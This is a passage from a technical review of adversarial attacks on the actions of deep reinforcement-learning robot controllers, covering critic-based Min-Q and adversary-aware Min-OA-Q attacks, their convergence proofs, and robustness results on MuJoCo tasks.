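With a step of ε/K, a component that starts at zero reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every update, so clipping never has any effect. Suppose the slope at the walker's knee is positive at first but turns negative once the hip torque has moved by 0.05. With steps of 0.01, the search lowers the knee torque five times and then raises it fifteen times, ending at +0.1, half the allowed change. Steps of 0.02 would have taken it to +0.2, where clipping would have stopped it.

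*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the small step, ε/K, as the typical choice in attacks on observations because it guarantees that the result stays within the bound. A search that clips after each update doesn't need that guarantee and can take larger steps, as WocaR-RL, an earlier method for training against falsified observations, does. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), WocaR-RL's search takes 50 steps, each one fiftieth of the full width of the allowed range, so it can cross from one side to the other.

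Even with larger steps, PGD can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest one in the box. Suppose the walker slows slightly if its ankle pushes less, but falls over if the ankle pushes 0.15 harder. The slope at the original action leads towards the slowdown, so a search that starts there never finds the fall. Starting from several random points helps. The attacker can also evaluate the critic at every corner of the box, since the box has at most 256 corners for any of these robots. If a corner has a lower value than the result of PGD, then PGD has missed the lowest point.

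### Why the attack depends on the critic

Lee and colleagues called the learned Q-function a "noisy proxy" for the true objective. They argued that the search still works because gradient descent on this proxy resembles noisy gradient descent on the true objective, which approximately converges to a local minimum. This argument suits random errors better than the errors of a learned Q-function, which are the same every time the search returns to the same point.

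For agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the proxy was the probability of each action, on the assumption that likely actions earn high returns. This works poorly for a Gaussian policy because the probability falls equally on both sides of the mean, so it can't show which side is harmful. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by training separate critics.

A critic learns from the actions in its data, and most of these are close to the policy's own choices. Suppose an attacker gathers data by running the walker's policy with TD3's usual exploration noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 per torque. The executed action is typically about 0.24 away from the chosen one, and the corners of the box at ε = 0.2 are twice as far away. The chance that the noise pushes all six torques at least 0.2 in the harmful direction is about 1 in 7 billion, and a training run has about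 a million steps. The critic therefore has to extrapolate to the corners. Data from TD3's own training cover a wider range of actions, because they include those of earlier versions of the policy.

Minimisation makes these errors worse. If the critic wrongly gives a harmless action a very low value, the search will tend to choose that action. TD3 uses two critics to counter the opposite problem, overestimation.

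Zhang and colleagues designed the Robust Sarsa critic to reduce this problem. Sarsa is a standard method for learning the Q-function of a fixed policy from the actions it takes. Their version minimises:

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) - Q(s, a)]² + λ · Σ max over â near a, of [Q(s, â) - Q(s, a)]²

The first term is the ordinary error in the Bellman equation. The second penalises the largest change in Q within a small box around each recorded action, for example 0.05 either way when actions run from 0 to 1. This removes sharp dips that the data do not support. The box starts at size zero and grows gradually during training. The weight λ needs tuning, because a very large penalty would also flatten the real slopes that the attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues tried several values and kept the critic that produced the lowest return.

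The attacker used the critic to change what the policy saw, so that the policy would choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. PPO does not learn a Q-function, so the state-value attack instead looks for an observation to which the policy's own value network gives a low value. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for one ordinary PPO policy per task.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | State-value attack | Sarsa critic without the penalty | Robust Sarsa critic |
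|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 2757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 2225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 716 | 1036 |

The walker appears almost unaffected by the state-value attack, but the same policy lost 80 percent of its return to an attack with a better critic. The penalty weakened the attack on this Humanoid policy but strengthened it on 13 of the 15 PPO-based policies that Zhang and colleagues tested. It also strengthened the attack on six of ten policies based on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3.

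They did not test action perturbations but noted that an attacker could use the same critic to search for the nearby action with the lowest value. That would be a Min-Q attack with a smoother critic.

Robust training may also affect the critic. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz studied this in Atari games, where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents trained to resist falsified observations. In a growing share of states, Korkmaz forced each agent to take the action its own Q-function ranked second, and measured how much the score fell.

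The ordinary agents lost less than the robustly trained ones. In the game BankHeist, their loss stayed below 55 percent of the possible drop even when Korkmaz changed a large share of their actions. Korkmaz concluded that ordinary training produces better value estimates for actions other than the best one, and suggested that robust training concentrates on keeping the top-ranked action first.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the second-best action is much worse than the best one in the situations the robust agents reach, even if their Q-functions rank it correctly. Still, the study gives a reason not to attack a robust policy with the critic from its own training, since errors in that critic could make the policy look safer than it is.

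Critic-based attacks are still in regular use. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes random noise and two such attacks among its baselines. The two attacks falsify observations to raise either the safety cost or the reward that the agents' own critics predict. Schott and colleagues also test with an attack that follows the critic's gradient back through the policy to the observation. They describe its perturbations as the most detrimental "from the critic point of view", but other perturbations may do more harm in the environment.

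### Telling a robust policy from a poor critic

A low return under Min-Q shows that the policy can do badly under perturbations within the limit, even if the critic is inaccurate, because the environment executed the perturbed actions. A high return may mean that the policy is robust, that the critic is wrong, or that the search failed.

The most direct way to check the critic is to measure the return it predicts. An evaluator can reset the simulator to a saved state, apply a + δ once, let the policy continue undisturbed, and compare the discounted return with Q(s, a + δ). Repeating this for the chosen δ and for some random corners shows whether the critic ranks perturbations correctly. If it does, and the chosen δ still lowers the return only slightly, the policy can probably withstand isolated attacks. It may still fail under consecutive attacks, because neither the critic nor this check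 accounts for later perturbations.

A check that requires less computation is to train two critics and compare their values. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) treats a large gap between two critics' values for the same state and action as a sign of uncertainty, and its attacker uses the gap to decide when to corrupt the rewards during training. An evaluator could compare the gap at a + δ with the gap at a. A much larger gap at the perturbed action suggests that the critics are extrapolating. A small gap is less informative, because two critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

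An attack that uses a critic should do more damage than random noise of the same size. If it doesn't, the critic or the search is suspect. For the walker in the table above, random noise lowered the return slightly more than the state-value attack did, which showed that the attack was poor even without the Robust Sarsa result.

An evaluator can check the search by increasing the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust Atari agents with 10 PGD steps and then with 50, and the scores did not fall any further. This check would not reveal a bad critic, because a longer search only finds a lower value according to the same inaccurate critic.

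A larger ε should also cause more damage. Nie and colleagues tested TD3 on Walker2d, where its nominal return is 3953, at four strengths:

| ε | Biggest | Min-Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3835 | 3576 |
| 0.2 | 3581 | 1938 |
| 0.3 | 2356 | 960 |
| 0.4 | 1508 | 480 |

The return under Min-Q falls steadily towards zero, as it should if the attack works. Min-Q at 0.2 also does more damage than Biggest at 0.3.

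### Results for ordinary PPO and TD3

At the standard strengths (0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other tasks), Min-Q reduced every ordinary policy's return by more than a third. The last column compares this reduction with the one under Biggest.

| Algorithm and task | Nominal | Min-Q | Loss | Loss relative to Biggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2964 | 540 | 82% | 2.2 times |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4324 | 2511 | 42% | 5.5 times |
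| PPO, Hopper | 3180 | 1551 | 51% | 3.5 times |
| TD3, Ant | 5548 | 3435 | 38% | 2.4 times |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3953 | 1938 | 51% | 5.4 times |
| TD3, Hopper | 3155 | 1110 | 65% | 2.0 times |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9745 | 5984 | 39% | 1.8 times |

The extra damage comes from the direction of the perturbations. The effect is clearest on Walker2d, where both policies kept more than 90 percent of their return under Biggest and lost about half under Min-Q. Tests that used only random perturbations would have made these policies look robust.

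The table is less useful for comparing PPO with TD3. On Ant, PPO lost 82 percent and TD3 lost 38 percent, but the attack used a different critic for each policy, and Nie and colleagues do not report how accurate the critics were. Part of the difference could come from a better critic for the PPO policy. Every score under Min-Q is an upper limit on the worst-case return, and it may be closer to that return for some policies than for others.

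### Training a policy with the Min-Q perturbation

Nie and colleagues also used an ordinary critic for training, in a baseline called PPO-Min-Q. It tests whether their own method needs an adversary-aware critic. Standard PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage A(s, a) is positive, meaning that the action did better than the policy's average in that state. PPO-Min-Q replaces the advantage with a weighted sum:

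Ã(s, a) = ω · A(s, a) + (1 - ω) · Q(s, a + δ*)

The weight ω lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and δ* is the most harmful perturbation within the allowed range. An action now scores well if it has a high value both without perturbation and under δ*.

The published formula for δ* does not match the description of the method. According to the text, PPO-Min-Q replaces the adversary-aware critic with an ordinary one, but the formula still defines δ* as the perturbation that minimises the adversary-aware critic, Q_adv. If the code follows the formula, the baseline would choose the perturbation with Q_adv, the component it was meant to remove, and evaluate it with Q. δ* would then generally not minimise Q. This may just be a copying error, since the formula for the main method is almost identical.

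The table shows the returns for PPO-Min-Q, with the difference from ordinary PPO in brackets.

| Task | Nominal | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2803 (-161) | 2381 (-48) | 1620 (-256) | 578 (+38) | -40 (+74) |
| Walker2d | 3993 (-331) | 3822 (-461) | 3596 (-396) | 2501 (-10) | 1415 (+96) |
| Hopper | 3240 (+60) | 3044 (+128) | 2921 (+208) | 2397 (+846) | 1852 (+379) |

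The method helped noticeably only on Hopper, where the return under Min-Q rose from 1551 to 2397. That gain is about 1.7 times the combined standard error of the two scores, so it is promising but not certain. On Ant and Walker2d, PPO-Min-Q made almost no difference under Min-Q, the attack it was meant to resist, and its scores were lower without an attack and under both random attacks. Training with random noise gave higher returns under Min-Q on both tasks, although the differences are within the margin of error.

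One likely reason is that the perturbation is applied only in the training calculation. If PPO-Min-Q gathers experience the same way as the main method, the robot executes its own actions unchanged and never has to recover from a harmful perturbation. A policy trained with random noise does visit the states that follow a disturbance.

The ordinary critic adds a second weakness, because it estimates the value of a perturbed action as if no more perturbations will follow. This rewards the walker for choosing actions from which it could recover if left alone, but under the real attack the next perturbation comes 0.008 seconds later. Hopper may have gained more because it has only three torques, which makes the values of nearby actions easier for a critic to learn.

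## Min-OA-Q: an adversary that plans over the whole episode

The Min-OA-Q attack searches the same box of perturbations as Min-Q, but with a critic that accounts for the attacker's later perturbations:

δ = argmin Q_adv(s, a + δ), with every component of δ between -ε and ε

Q_adv(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the environment executes a now and the attacker applies the most harmful perturbation at every later step. An attacker who uses it can choose a perturbation that does little damage now but brings the agent into a state where the next one does a lot.

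### A car on a road

A small example shows how much this can matter. A car drives along the centre of a road, and an attacker can push it left or right at each step. From the centre, a push to the left gives a reward of −1 and the car returns to the centre. A push to the right gives a reward of 0 and moves the car to the edge. At the edge, another push to the right gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, while a push to the left, or no push, gives a reward of 0 and returns the car to the centre. The discount factor is 0.9.

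Without any pushes, the car stays in the centre and incurs no cost. An ordinary critic assigns a cost of 1 to a left push and 0 to a right push, because the car would recover from the edge if it were not pushed again. Min-Q therefore pushes left at every step, for a total discounted cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Pushing right twice causes a cost of 100 on the second push, or 0.9 × 100 = 90 after discounting.

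Random pushes also do far more damage than Min-Q. Let C and E be the expected costs from the centre and the edge when each push is a coin toss:

C = ½(1 + 0.9C) + ½(0.9E)

E = ½(100) + ½(0.9C)

The solution is C ≈ 66. Coin-toss noise sometimes moves the car to the edge and then pushes it right again, whereas Min-Q always keeps it in the centre. A policy could therefore look safe under Min-Q and fail under noise.

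The gap depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, constant left pushes would reduce the return by 100 and two right pushes by 99, so Min-Q would be the stronger attack by one point.

### The adversary-aware Bellman operator

To estimate Q_adv, Nie and colleagues change the target in the Bellman equation. They replace the value of the policy's next action with its value after the most harmful perturbation:

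(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E over s′ of [min over δ of E over a′ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)]

T is an operator that takes a guess for the function Q_adv and returns an improved one. The minimum applies only to the next state, because a is already the action that the environment executes, whether or not it was perturbed. If ε is 0, the equation reduces to the ordinary one.

In the road example, we start with a guess of zero everywhere and apply the operator repeatedly. The table shows returns with the sign reversed, so the attacker prefers larger numbers.

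| Updates | Centre, push left | Centre, push right | Edge, push left | Edge, push right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 82 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| 4 | 82 | 90 | 81 | 100 |

After one update, the costs match those of the ordinary critic, and a left push appears worse for the car. The second update carries the cost of 100 back from the edge to the centre, so the attacker now prefers to push right. The third raises the cost of a left push to 82 (1 + 0.9 × 90), because the attacker can still push right twice afterwards, and the fourth changes nothing.

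For a PPO policy, Q_adv may slightly overestimate the worst-case return because the formula assumes that the adversary chooses one δ before the policy samples a′. The actual adversary sees the sampled action first, so it can do at least as much harm.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced an operator of this kind as part of WocaR-RL, for attackers who falsify observations. It takes the minimum over every action that the attacker could trick the policy into choosing. That set depends on the policy network and is hard to compute exactly, so they calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output. They point out in an appendix that action attacks don't require this step, because the reachable actions are the box around the policy's choice.

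### Why the updates converge to the worst case

The operator is a contraction. If two guesses Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most d for every state and action, then applying the operator to both gives results that differ by at most γd.

1. Apply the operator to both. The reward R(s, a) is the same in each, so it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.
2. Pick any next state s′ and any perturbation δ. The values of a′ + δ differ by at most d, and so do their averages over a′.
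3. Take the δ that gives the lowest average under Q₂. Under Q₁, the same δ gives at most d more, so the minimum for Q₁ is at most d above the minimum for Q₂. The same argument works with Q₁ and Q₂ swapped, so the two minima differ by at most d.
4. Averaging over s′ cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd.

In symbols, with ‖·‖∞ for the largest difference:

‖TQ₁ - TQ₂‖∞ ≤ γ · ‖Q₁ - Q₂‖∞

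By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the operator leaves exactly one function unchanged, and repeated updates converge to that function from any starting guess. After k updates, the error is at most γ^k times the original error. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates are enough to reduce it to 1 percent.

We still need to show that the fixed point, Q*, is the policy's value against its most harmful adversary. Let Q_ν be the return that the policy gets against any adversary ν. If the attacker replaces ν's perturbation at the next step with the most harmful one, the return cannot rise, so TQ_ν ≤ Q_ν. The operator also preserves order, because lowering the values on the right-hand side never raises the result. Applying T repeatedly, starting from Q_ν, therefore never raises the values, and they converge to Q*, so Q* ≤ Q_ν for every adversary.

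An attacker that always picks the δ that minimises Q* reaches this limit. The minimum in the operator is then the value of the attacker's own choice, so Q* is the return against that attacker.

This adversary is the most harmful one from every state, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. An attacker with an exact Q_adv can therefore choose each perturbation separately and still follow the best long-term plan. Nie and colleagues prove the second part differently, by expanding the fixed-point equation into a sum of rewards. Their printed expansion omits the discount factors on later rewards, but restoring them does not change the conclusion.

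### Training the critic on a fixed policy

A walking robot has infinitely many states, so the update cannot run in all of them. Nie and colleagues train a neural network instead, with the policy's weights fixed. For a deterministic policy μ and a given ε, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run μ with exploration noise to collect some initial experience.
2. At each later step, search for the δ that minimises the current Q_adv, and execute μ(s) + δ.
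3. Store the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state.
4. Draw a batch of stored steps and compute a target for each one: y = r + γ · min over δ of Q′_adv(s′, a′ + δ). Here Q′_adv is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and a′ is the policy's action at s′ plus a little noise. If the episode ended at that step, the target is just r.
5. Adjust Q_adv to bring its estimates closer to the targets, update the slow copy, and return to step 2.

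Because the attack runs while the critic learns, the data include actions at the edges of the box and the states that follow them. This reduces the extrapolation that can weaken Min-Q. It also corrects the critic when it rates a harmless perturbation as very damaging, because the attacker tries that perturbation and the recorded result raises the estimate.

The opposite error, in which the critic rates a harmful perturbation as harmless, can persist because the attacker is unlikely to try that perturbation and the algorithm adds no exploration noise after the initial stage. In the road example, an attacker that initially favored left pushes would learn of the danger at the edge only if the initial data contained it.

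*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) gives indirect evidence that experience under attack matters. Its experiments combined WocaR-RL with soft actor-critic, which, like TD3, learns from stored experience. As the allowed attack grew, performance fell sharply and training collapsed. The paper suggests this happened because no adversary was present while the policy was improving, so the worst-case estimates steadily worsened. These experiments trained a policy against falsified observations, which is harder than evaluating a fixed policy.

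Two details of the algorithm may bias the critic towards pessimism. The first is the noise in a′, which can reach 0.5 per torque with TD3's default settings. At ε = 0.2, the perturbed action in the target can therefore be 0.7 away from the policy's choice, compared with at most 0.2 in the actual attack. The second is the use of a single network. As in Min-Q, the minimum over δ tends to select actions that the critic underestimates, but here the target also passes those errors on to earlier states. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates would counter this. A uniform bias would not affect the attack, because the attacker only needs to rank perturbations correctly, but the bias may not be uniform.

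### The look-ahead attack of 2019

Lee and colleagues had already compared a myopic attack, the early form of Min-Q, with one that plans ahead. Their Look-ahead Action Space attack chooses a sequence of perturbations over a window of H steps:

minimise Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ + δⱼ) inside the window + Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ) after it, with a total budget B for the perturbations

For a fair comparison, the myopic attack received B/H at every step. The main experiment used a PPO policy on Lunar Lander. The agent controls a spacecraft with two numbers, one for the vertical engine and one for the sideways engines. Each setting ran for ten episodes.

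| Window H | Total budget B | Myopic budget per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3, 4 or 5 | 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 |
| 10 | 3, 4 or 5 | 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 |

With H = 5 and B = 3, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return. At B = 5, the myopic attack also clearly lowered it, but the look-ahead attack reduced it severely. Both attacks were generally weaker with the longer window, which spreads the same budget over more steps. Lee and colleagues published the returns as box plots without a table of averages, so the look-ahead attack's advantage is hard to quantify precisely.

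The same pattern appeared on Bipedal Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, although the tasks differed in sensitivity. At the smallest budget tested, B = 2, even the myopic attack lowered returns substantially on HalfCheetah but made little difference on the walker. The look-ahead attack's advantage shrank at large budgets, where the myopic attack already did most of the possible damage.

The algorithm accounts for the future less fully than the formula does. At each step, it simulates the next H steps in a copy of the environment, computes a myopic perturbation for each, and divides the budget among them. It then executes the first perturbation and plans again with the remaining budget. The published pseudocode advances the simulation with the policy's unperturbed actions, so the attacker plans when to use the budget without accounting for how the perturbations change later states. On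 the road, the simulated car would stay in the centre, so the attacker would never discover the edge.

Part of the advantage also comes from being able to exceed B/H at a vulnerable moment. Min-Q and Min-OA-Q have the same limit ε at every step, so they cannot save up a budget for such a moment.

Still, attacks did more damage when Lee and colleagues spread the budget over many steps than when they concentrated it on a few. After a concentrated attack, the agent often had time to recover. For example, if the attack switched off the lander's vertical engine, the policy could fire it again before a crash. When the attack was spread out, the lander never returned to its normal path. This supports the reasoning behind Q_adv, which assumes that the attack continues.

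Planning in a simulator takes a lot of computation. To copy the current state, Lee and colleagues replayed all earlier actions from the start of the episode, which adds up to about 500,000 replayed steps for an episode of 1,000. They noted that direct access to the simulator's state would avoid this. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng instead planned attacks with a learned model of the dynamics, and these attacks degraded performance more than attacks without such a model. Q_adv doesn't need to simulate the future at attack time because it is trained to output a single number that already accounts for later consequences.

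### The κ operator

Pessimistic targets are also older than Q_adv. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, considered an attacker who occasionally takes over the controls. If this happens with probability p at each step, their κ operator gives the target

r + γ · [(1 - p) · max over a of Q(s′, a) + p · min over a of Q(s′, a)]

The agent assumes that it will choose the best action when it is in control and that the attacker will choose the worst one otherwise. Because the attack appears only in the learning target, the agent can prepare for an attack without experiencing one. Klima and colleagues prove that the values converge, and that they approach those of ordinary Q-learning as p goes to zero. They compare their method to Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning (2003) and Littman's Minimax-Q (1994), which learns to play games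 where one player's gain is the other's loss.

The κ operator is closely related to the adversary-aware operator, but it limits how often the attacker interferes rather than how far each action can move. Klima and colleagues also define a version that replaces the maximum with the average over the current policy's actions. If p is 1 and the minimum covers only actions within ε of a deterministic policy's choice, that version is the adversary-aware target.

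Planning can help the attacker even when attacks are rare. Suppose the attacker on the road controls each step with probability p and nobody pushes the car otherwise. Pushing right becomes the better strategy once p exceeds about 1.1 percent, because a crash reduces the car's reward so much more than a left push does.

### Results for ordinary PPO and TD3

Min-OA-Q was the strongest of the four attacks on every ordinary policy that Nie and colleagues tested. The table uses the same attack strengths as before.

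| Algorithm and task | Nominal | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q | Loss under Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2964 | 540 | -114 | 104% |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4324 | 2511 | 1319 | 69% |
| PPO, Hopper | 3180 | 1551 | 1473 | 54% |
| TD3, Ant | 5548 | 3435 | 719 | 87% |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3953 | 1938 | 740 | 81% |
| TD3, Hopper | 3155 | 1110 | 621 | 80% |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9745 | 5984 | 2941 | 70% |

The largest differences are for TD3 on Ant and HalfCheetah, where Min-OA-Q lowered the return by a further 2,716 and 3,043 points, both at least four times the combined margin of error. For PPO on Hopper, the difference of 78 points is well within the margin, so there is no evidence that planning helped. The negative return for PPO on Ant has a margin of ±217, so it is best read as a complete loss of performance.

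Min-OA-Q also changes how TD3 compares with PPO. On Ant, TD3 loses most of the advantage it had over PPO under Min-Q. On Walker2d and Hopper, it loses a larger share of its return than PPO does.

Nie and colleagues repeated the attack on TD3 in Walker2d at several strengths. The return was 2492 at ε = 0.1, 740 at 0.2, 359 at 0.3 and 95 at 0.4. Min-Q left higher returns even with an extra 0.1 of torque, 960 at 0.3 and 480 at 0.4, so in this range planning lowered the return at least as much as the extra torque did. The walker earns a point for each step it stays upright, so under Min-OA-Q at 0.4 it must have fallen within about 95 steps, or 0.8 seconds, unless it was moving backwards.

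Planning may not explain the whole difference between the columns. The adversary-aware critic learns from experience under attack, which makes it more accurate near the limits of the box. Nie and colleagues do not say how they gathered the data for the ordinary critics. If the data came from undisturbed runs, poor estimates would account for some of Min-Q's weakness. Training both critics on the same data from attacked runs would separate the effect of planning from that of more accurate estimates.

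The attack also plans less far ahead than a full episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps 5 percent of its weight, but the table lists the undiscounted return over the episode. Q_adv may therefore underestimate how much an attack lowers the reported score by slowing the walker for a long time.

### Comparison with a separately trained adversary

An attacker can also train a second agent that is rewarded for lowering the first agent's return. Q_adv with its sign reversed is the optimal Q-function for that second agent. The algorithm above is therefore a form of Q-learning for the adversary, with a gradient search over δ in place of a separate policy network.

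A separate network produces each perturbation in a single pass, so the attack runs faster after training. The network can also learn directly from the returns it causes, so it depends less on the accuracy of a critic. But it adds another source of error, because it may not output the δ that its critic rates as most harmful.

Nie and colleagues avoided a trained adversary to reduce the experience needed, but their attack also requires new experience for each policy and each ε. They report neither the number of training steps nor a comparison with a trained adversary. Their reason is more convincing for robust training, where the policy keeps changing and the adversary must be updated to match, than for a single test of a finished policy.

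*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes such an adversary for action attacks. It learns to steer a fixed policy towards a goal the attacker has chosen, not just to lower the return. The attacker needs a working copy of the policy and the environment, but not access to the policy's internal structure. A critic trained on the agent's reward would be of little use for this attack because it contains no information about the attacker's goal.

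Most of the evidence on trained adversaries comes from attacks that falsify observations. Sun and colleagues attacked ordinary PPO policies with the Robust Sarsa critic, with an adversary that learns to produce falsified observations directly, and with their own method. In their method, a learned component selects how the policy's action should change, and a search then finds an observation that causes that change.

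| Task | No attack | Robust Sarsa critic | Learned adversary | Two-part method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 489 | -660 | -356 |
| Ant | 5687 | 268 | -872 | -2580 |

Both trained attacks beat the critic-based one on all four tasks. But in Atari games, the directly learned adversary often failed. It left one agent's score in Pong at 20 out of a possible 21, while a simple gradient attack of the same size reduced it to -10. A perturbation in Atari is an entire image, which is a huge space to explore by trial and error. An action perturbation for the robots in this comparison has three to eight components, so a trained adversary should be practical and would be a useful check on Min-OA-Q.

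### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

An experiment measures a policy's return against one adversary, ν̂, and not the minimum over all adversaries within the limit:

min over ν of V(π, ν) ≤ V(π, ν̂)

Apart from sampling error, the true worst-case return cannot be higher than the measured return, but it may be lower. This applies to Min-OA-Q too, because its proof of optimality assumes the exact fixed point and an exact search for δ, while the attacker uses a trained network and a limited number of gradient steps.

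The two-part method can lower scores far more than the learned adversary, the strongest attack known before it. Sun and colleagues tested both attacks on two PPO variants designed to withstand falsified observations. SA-PPO learns to give similar actions for similar observations, and ATLA-PPO trains alongside a learned adversary. On Ant, with the same limit on the perturbation, SA-PPO scored 2511 under the learned adversary and -1296 under the two-part method. ATLA-PPO scored 3765 and 220, respectively.

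Upper bounds can also rank policies in the wrong order. On Walker2d, SA-PPO scored higher than ATLA-PPO under the Robust Sarsa attack, 3808 to 3239, but lower under the learned adversary, 2908 to 3663. The same problem affects comparisons that use only a myopic attack on actions. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared PPO, TD3 and three other algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks. Its only gradient-based attack on actions was the myopic one from 2019, and the TD3 results on Ant show how much such an attack can miss.

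A sensible response is to run several attacks on each policy and report the lowest return. Liang and colleagues trained 100 adversaries for each type of learned attack and reported the worst result. Since the lowest of 100 noisy scores is partly due to luck, an evaluator should run the adversary that produced it again on new episodes.

The critic, Q_adv, predicts the discounted return under the most harmful attack, so an evaluator can also check it against the discounted return the policy actually collects under attack. If the policy collects less than predicted, the critic overestimates the worst-case return, because the true worst case must be at least as bad as the observed attack. If the policy collects much more, the critic may underestimate the worst-case return or rank the perturbations wrongly.

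In principle, the contraction property gives a bound from below. Suppose that applying the exact operator to the trained critic changes its value by at most r for any state and action. The distance from the critic to the fixed point is then at most r plus γ times that same distance, which gives

‖Q_adv - Q*‖∞ ≤ r / (1 - γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 point in each update can lead to an error of up to 100 points in the final value, which is a quarter of the discounted return of a walker that earns 4 points a step. Calculating the bound also requires knowing the largest error over all states and actions, but an evaluator can measure errors only where there are data. There is therefore no guaranteed lower limit on the worst-case return for a simulated robot with a continuous state.

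## Training against a second network that learns to interfere

An adversary network can also learn alongside the policy during training. The adversary learns to interfere in ways that lower the policy's return, and the policy adjusts to that interference. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning, and Tessler and colleagues applied it to actions in 2019.

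### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The 2017 adversary pushes on the robot's body instead of changing its torques. It applies a force to each of the walker's feet, or to HalfCheetah's torso and both feet. Training alternates between updating the agent with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the agent fixed. If the adversary never changed, the agent could learn to resist only that adversary's pushes.

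Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. In tests without any disturbance, the best policy trained against an adversary scored 5854 on Walker2d and 5444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5418 and 5093 for ordinary TRPO. On Hopper the scores were almost equal, at 3590 with the adversary and 3614 without. The policies trained against an adversary also kept more of their return when the robot's mass or the friction of the ground changed.

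The adversaries learned to plan ahead. In InvertedPendulum, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm, because the agent could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports poor safety and efficiency from this kind of training, probably because the adversary became too strong for the agent to recover. Training went better when the adversary also earned a cooperative reward and each side learned against an average of its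 opponent's past behaviour. Lee and Lee likewise note that the adversary can converge faster than the agent. The method is still used, for example with PPO in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025).

Pinto and colleagues also considered an adversary with the same controls as the agent, like a driving student and an instructor fighting for control of a dual-control car. They preferred an adversary that applies forces to the robot's body, because these forces can affect the robot in ways its own motors cannot. Tessler and colleagues chose shared controls, so their adversary needs no special access to the simulator's physics. A single number, α, sets the adversary's power.

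### The probabilistic and noisy games

The probabilistic game represents a sudden push. At each step, the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With α = 0.1, the adversary controls about 100 steps of a 1,000-step walk, and on those steps it can set all six torques to any value.

In the noisy game, the adversary interferes at every step, but only partly. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the environment executes

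(1 - α) · a + α · b

With α = 0.1, an intended torque of 0.5 can become any value between 0.35 and 0.55. This game represents a constant force or an incorrect mass. Of the two games, it is closer to the bounded perturbations in the four attacks, although its limits are not symmetrical around the intended torque.

### Why the probabilistic game is easier to solve

Suppose Q(s, a) already accounts for all later interference. In the probabilistic game, the expected value of a state is then

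(1 - α) · Q(s, a) + α · Q(s, b)

No term contains both actions, so the agent's best choice does not depend on the adversary's action at the same step. The agent can always pick the action with the highest Q, and the adversary can always pick the action with the lowest. Tessler and colleagues use this separation to prove that the game has an optimal deterministic policy. The resulting update is the same as the κ operator of Klima and colleagues, with α as the probability of an attack.

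The optimal policy is still more cautious than an ordinary one because Q includes the risk of later takeovers. A long stride that leaves the walker badly balanced gets a lower value, since a takeover at the next step could make it fall.

If the task has a finite number of states and its rewards and dynamics are known, the following procedure finds the solution:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it.
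2. In each state, find the adversary's most harmful action according to the current values.
3. Move the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards that action, and return to step 1.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 - η + γη. With η = 1, the error shrinks as fast as under the adversary-aware operator. With η = 0.1, the same reduction takes about ten times as many rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the smaller steps to be less sensitive to errors in the values, but they did not prove it. The values approach the solution from above, so stopping early makes the agent look more robust than it is.

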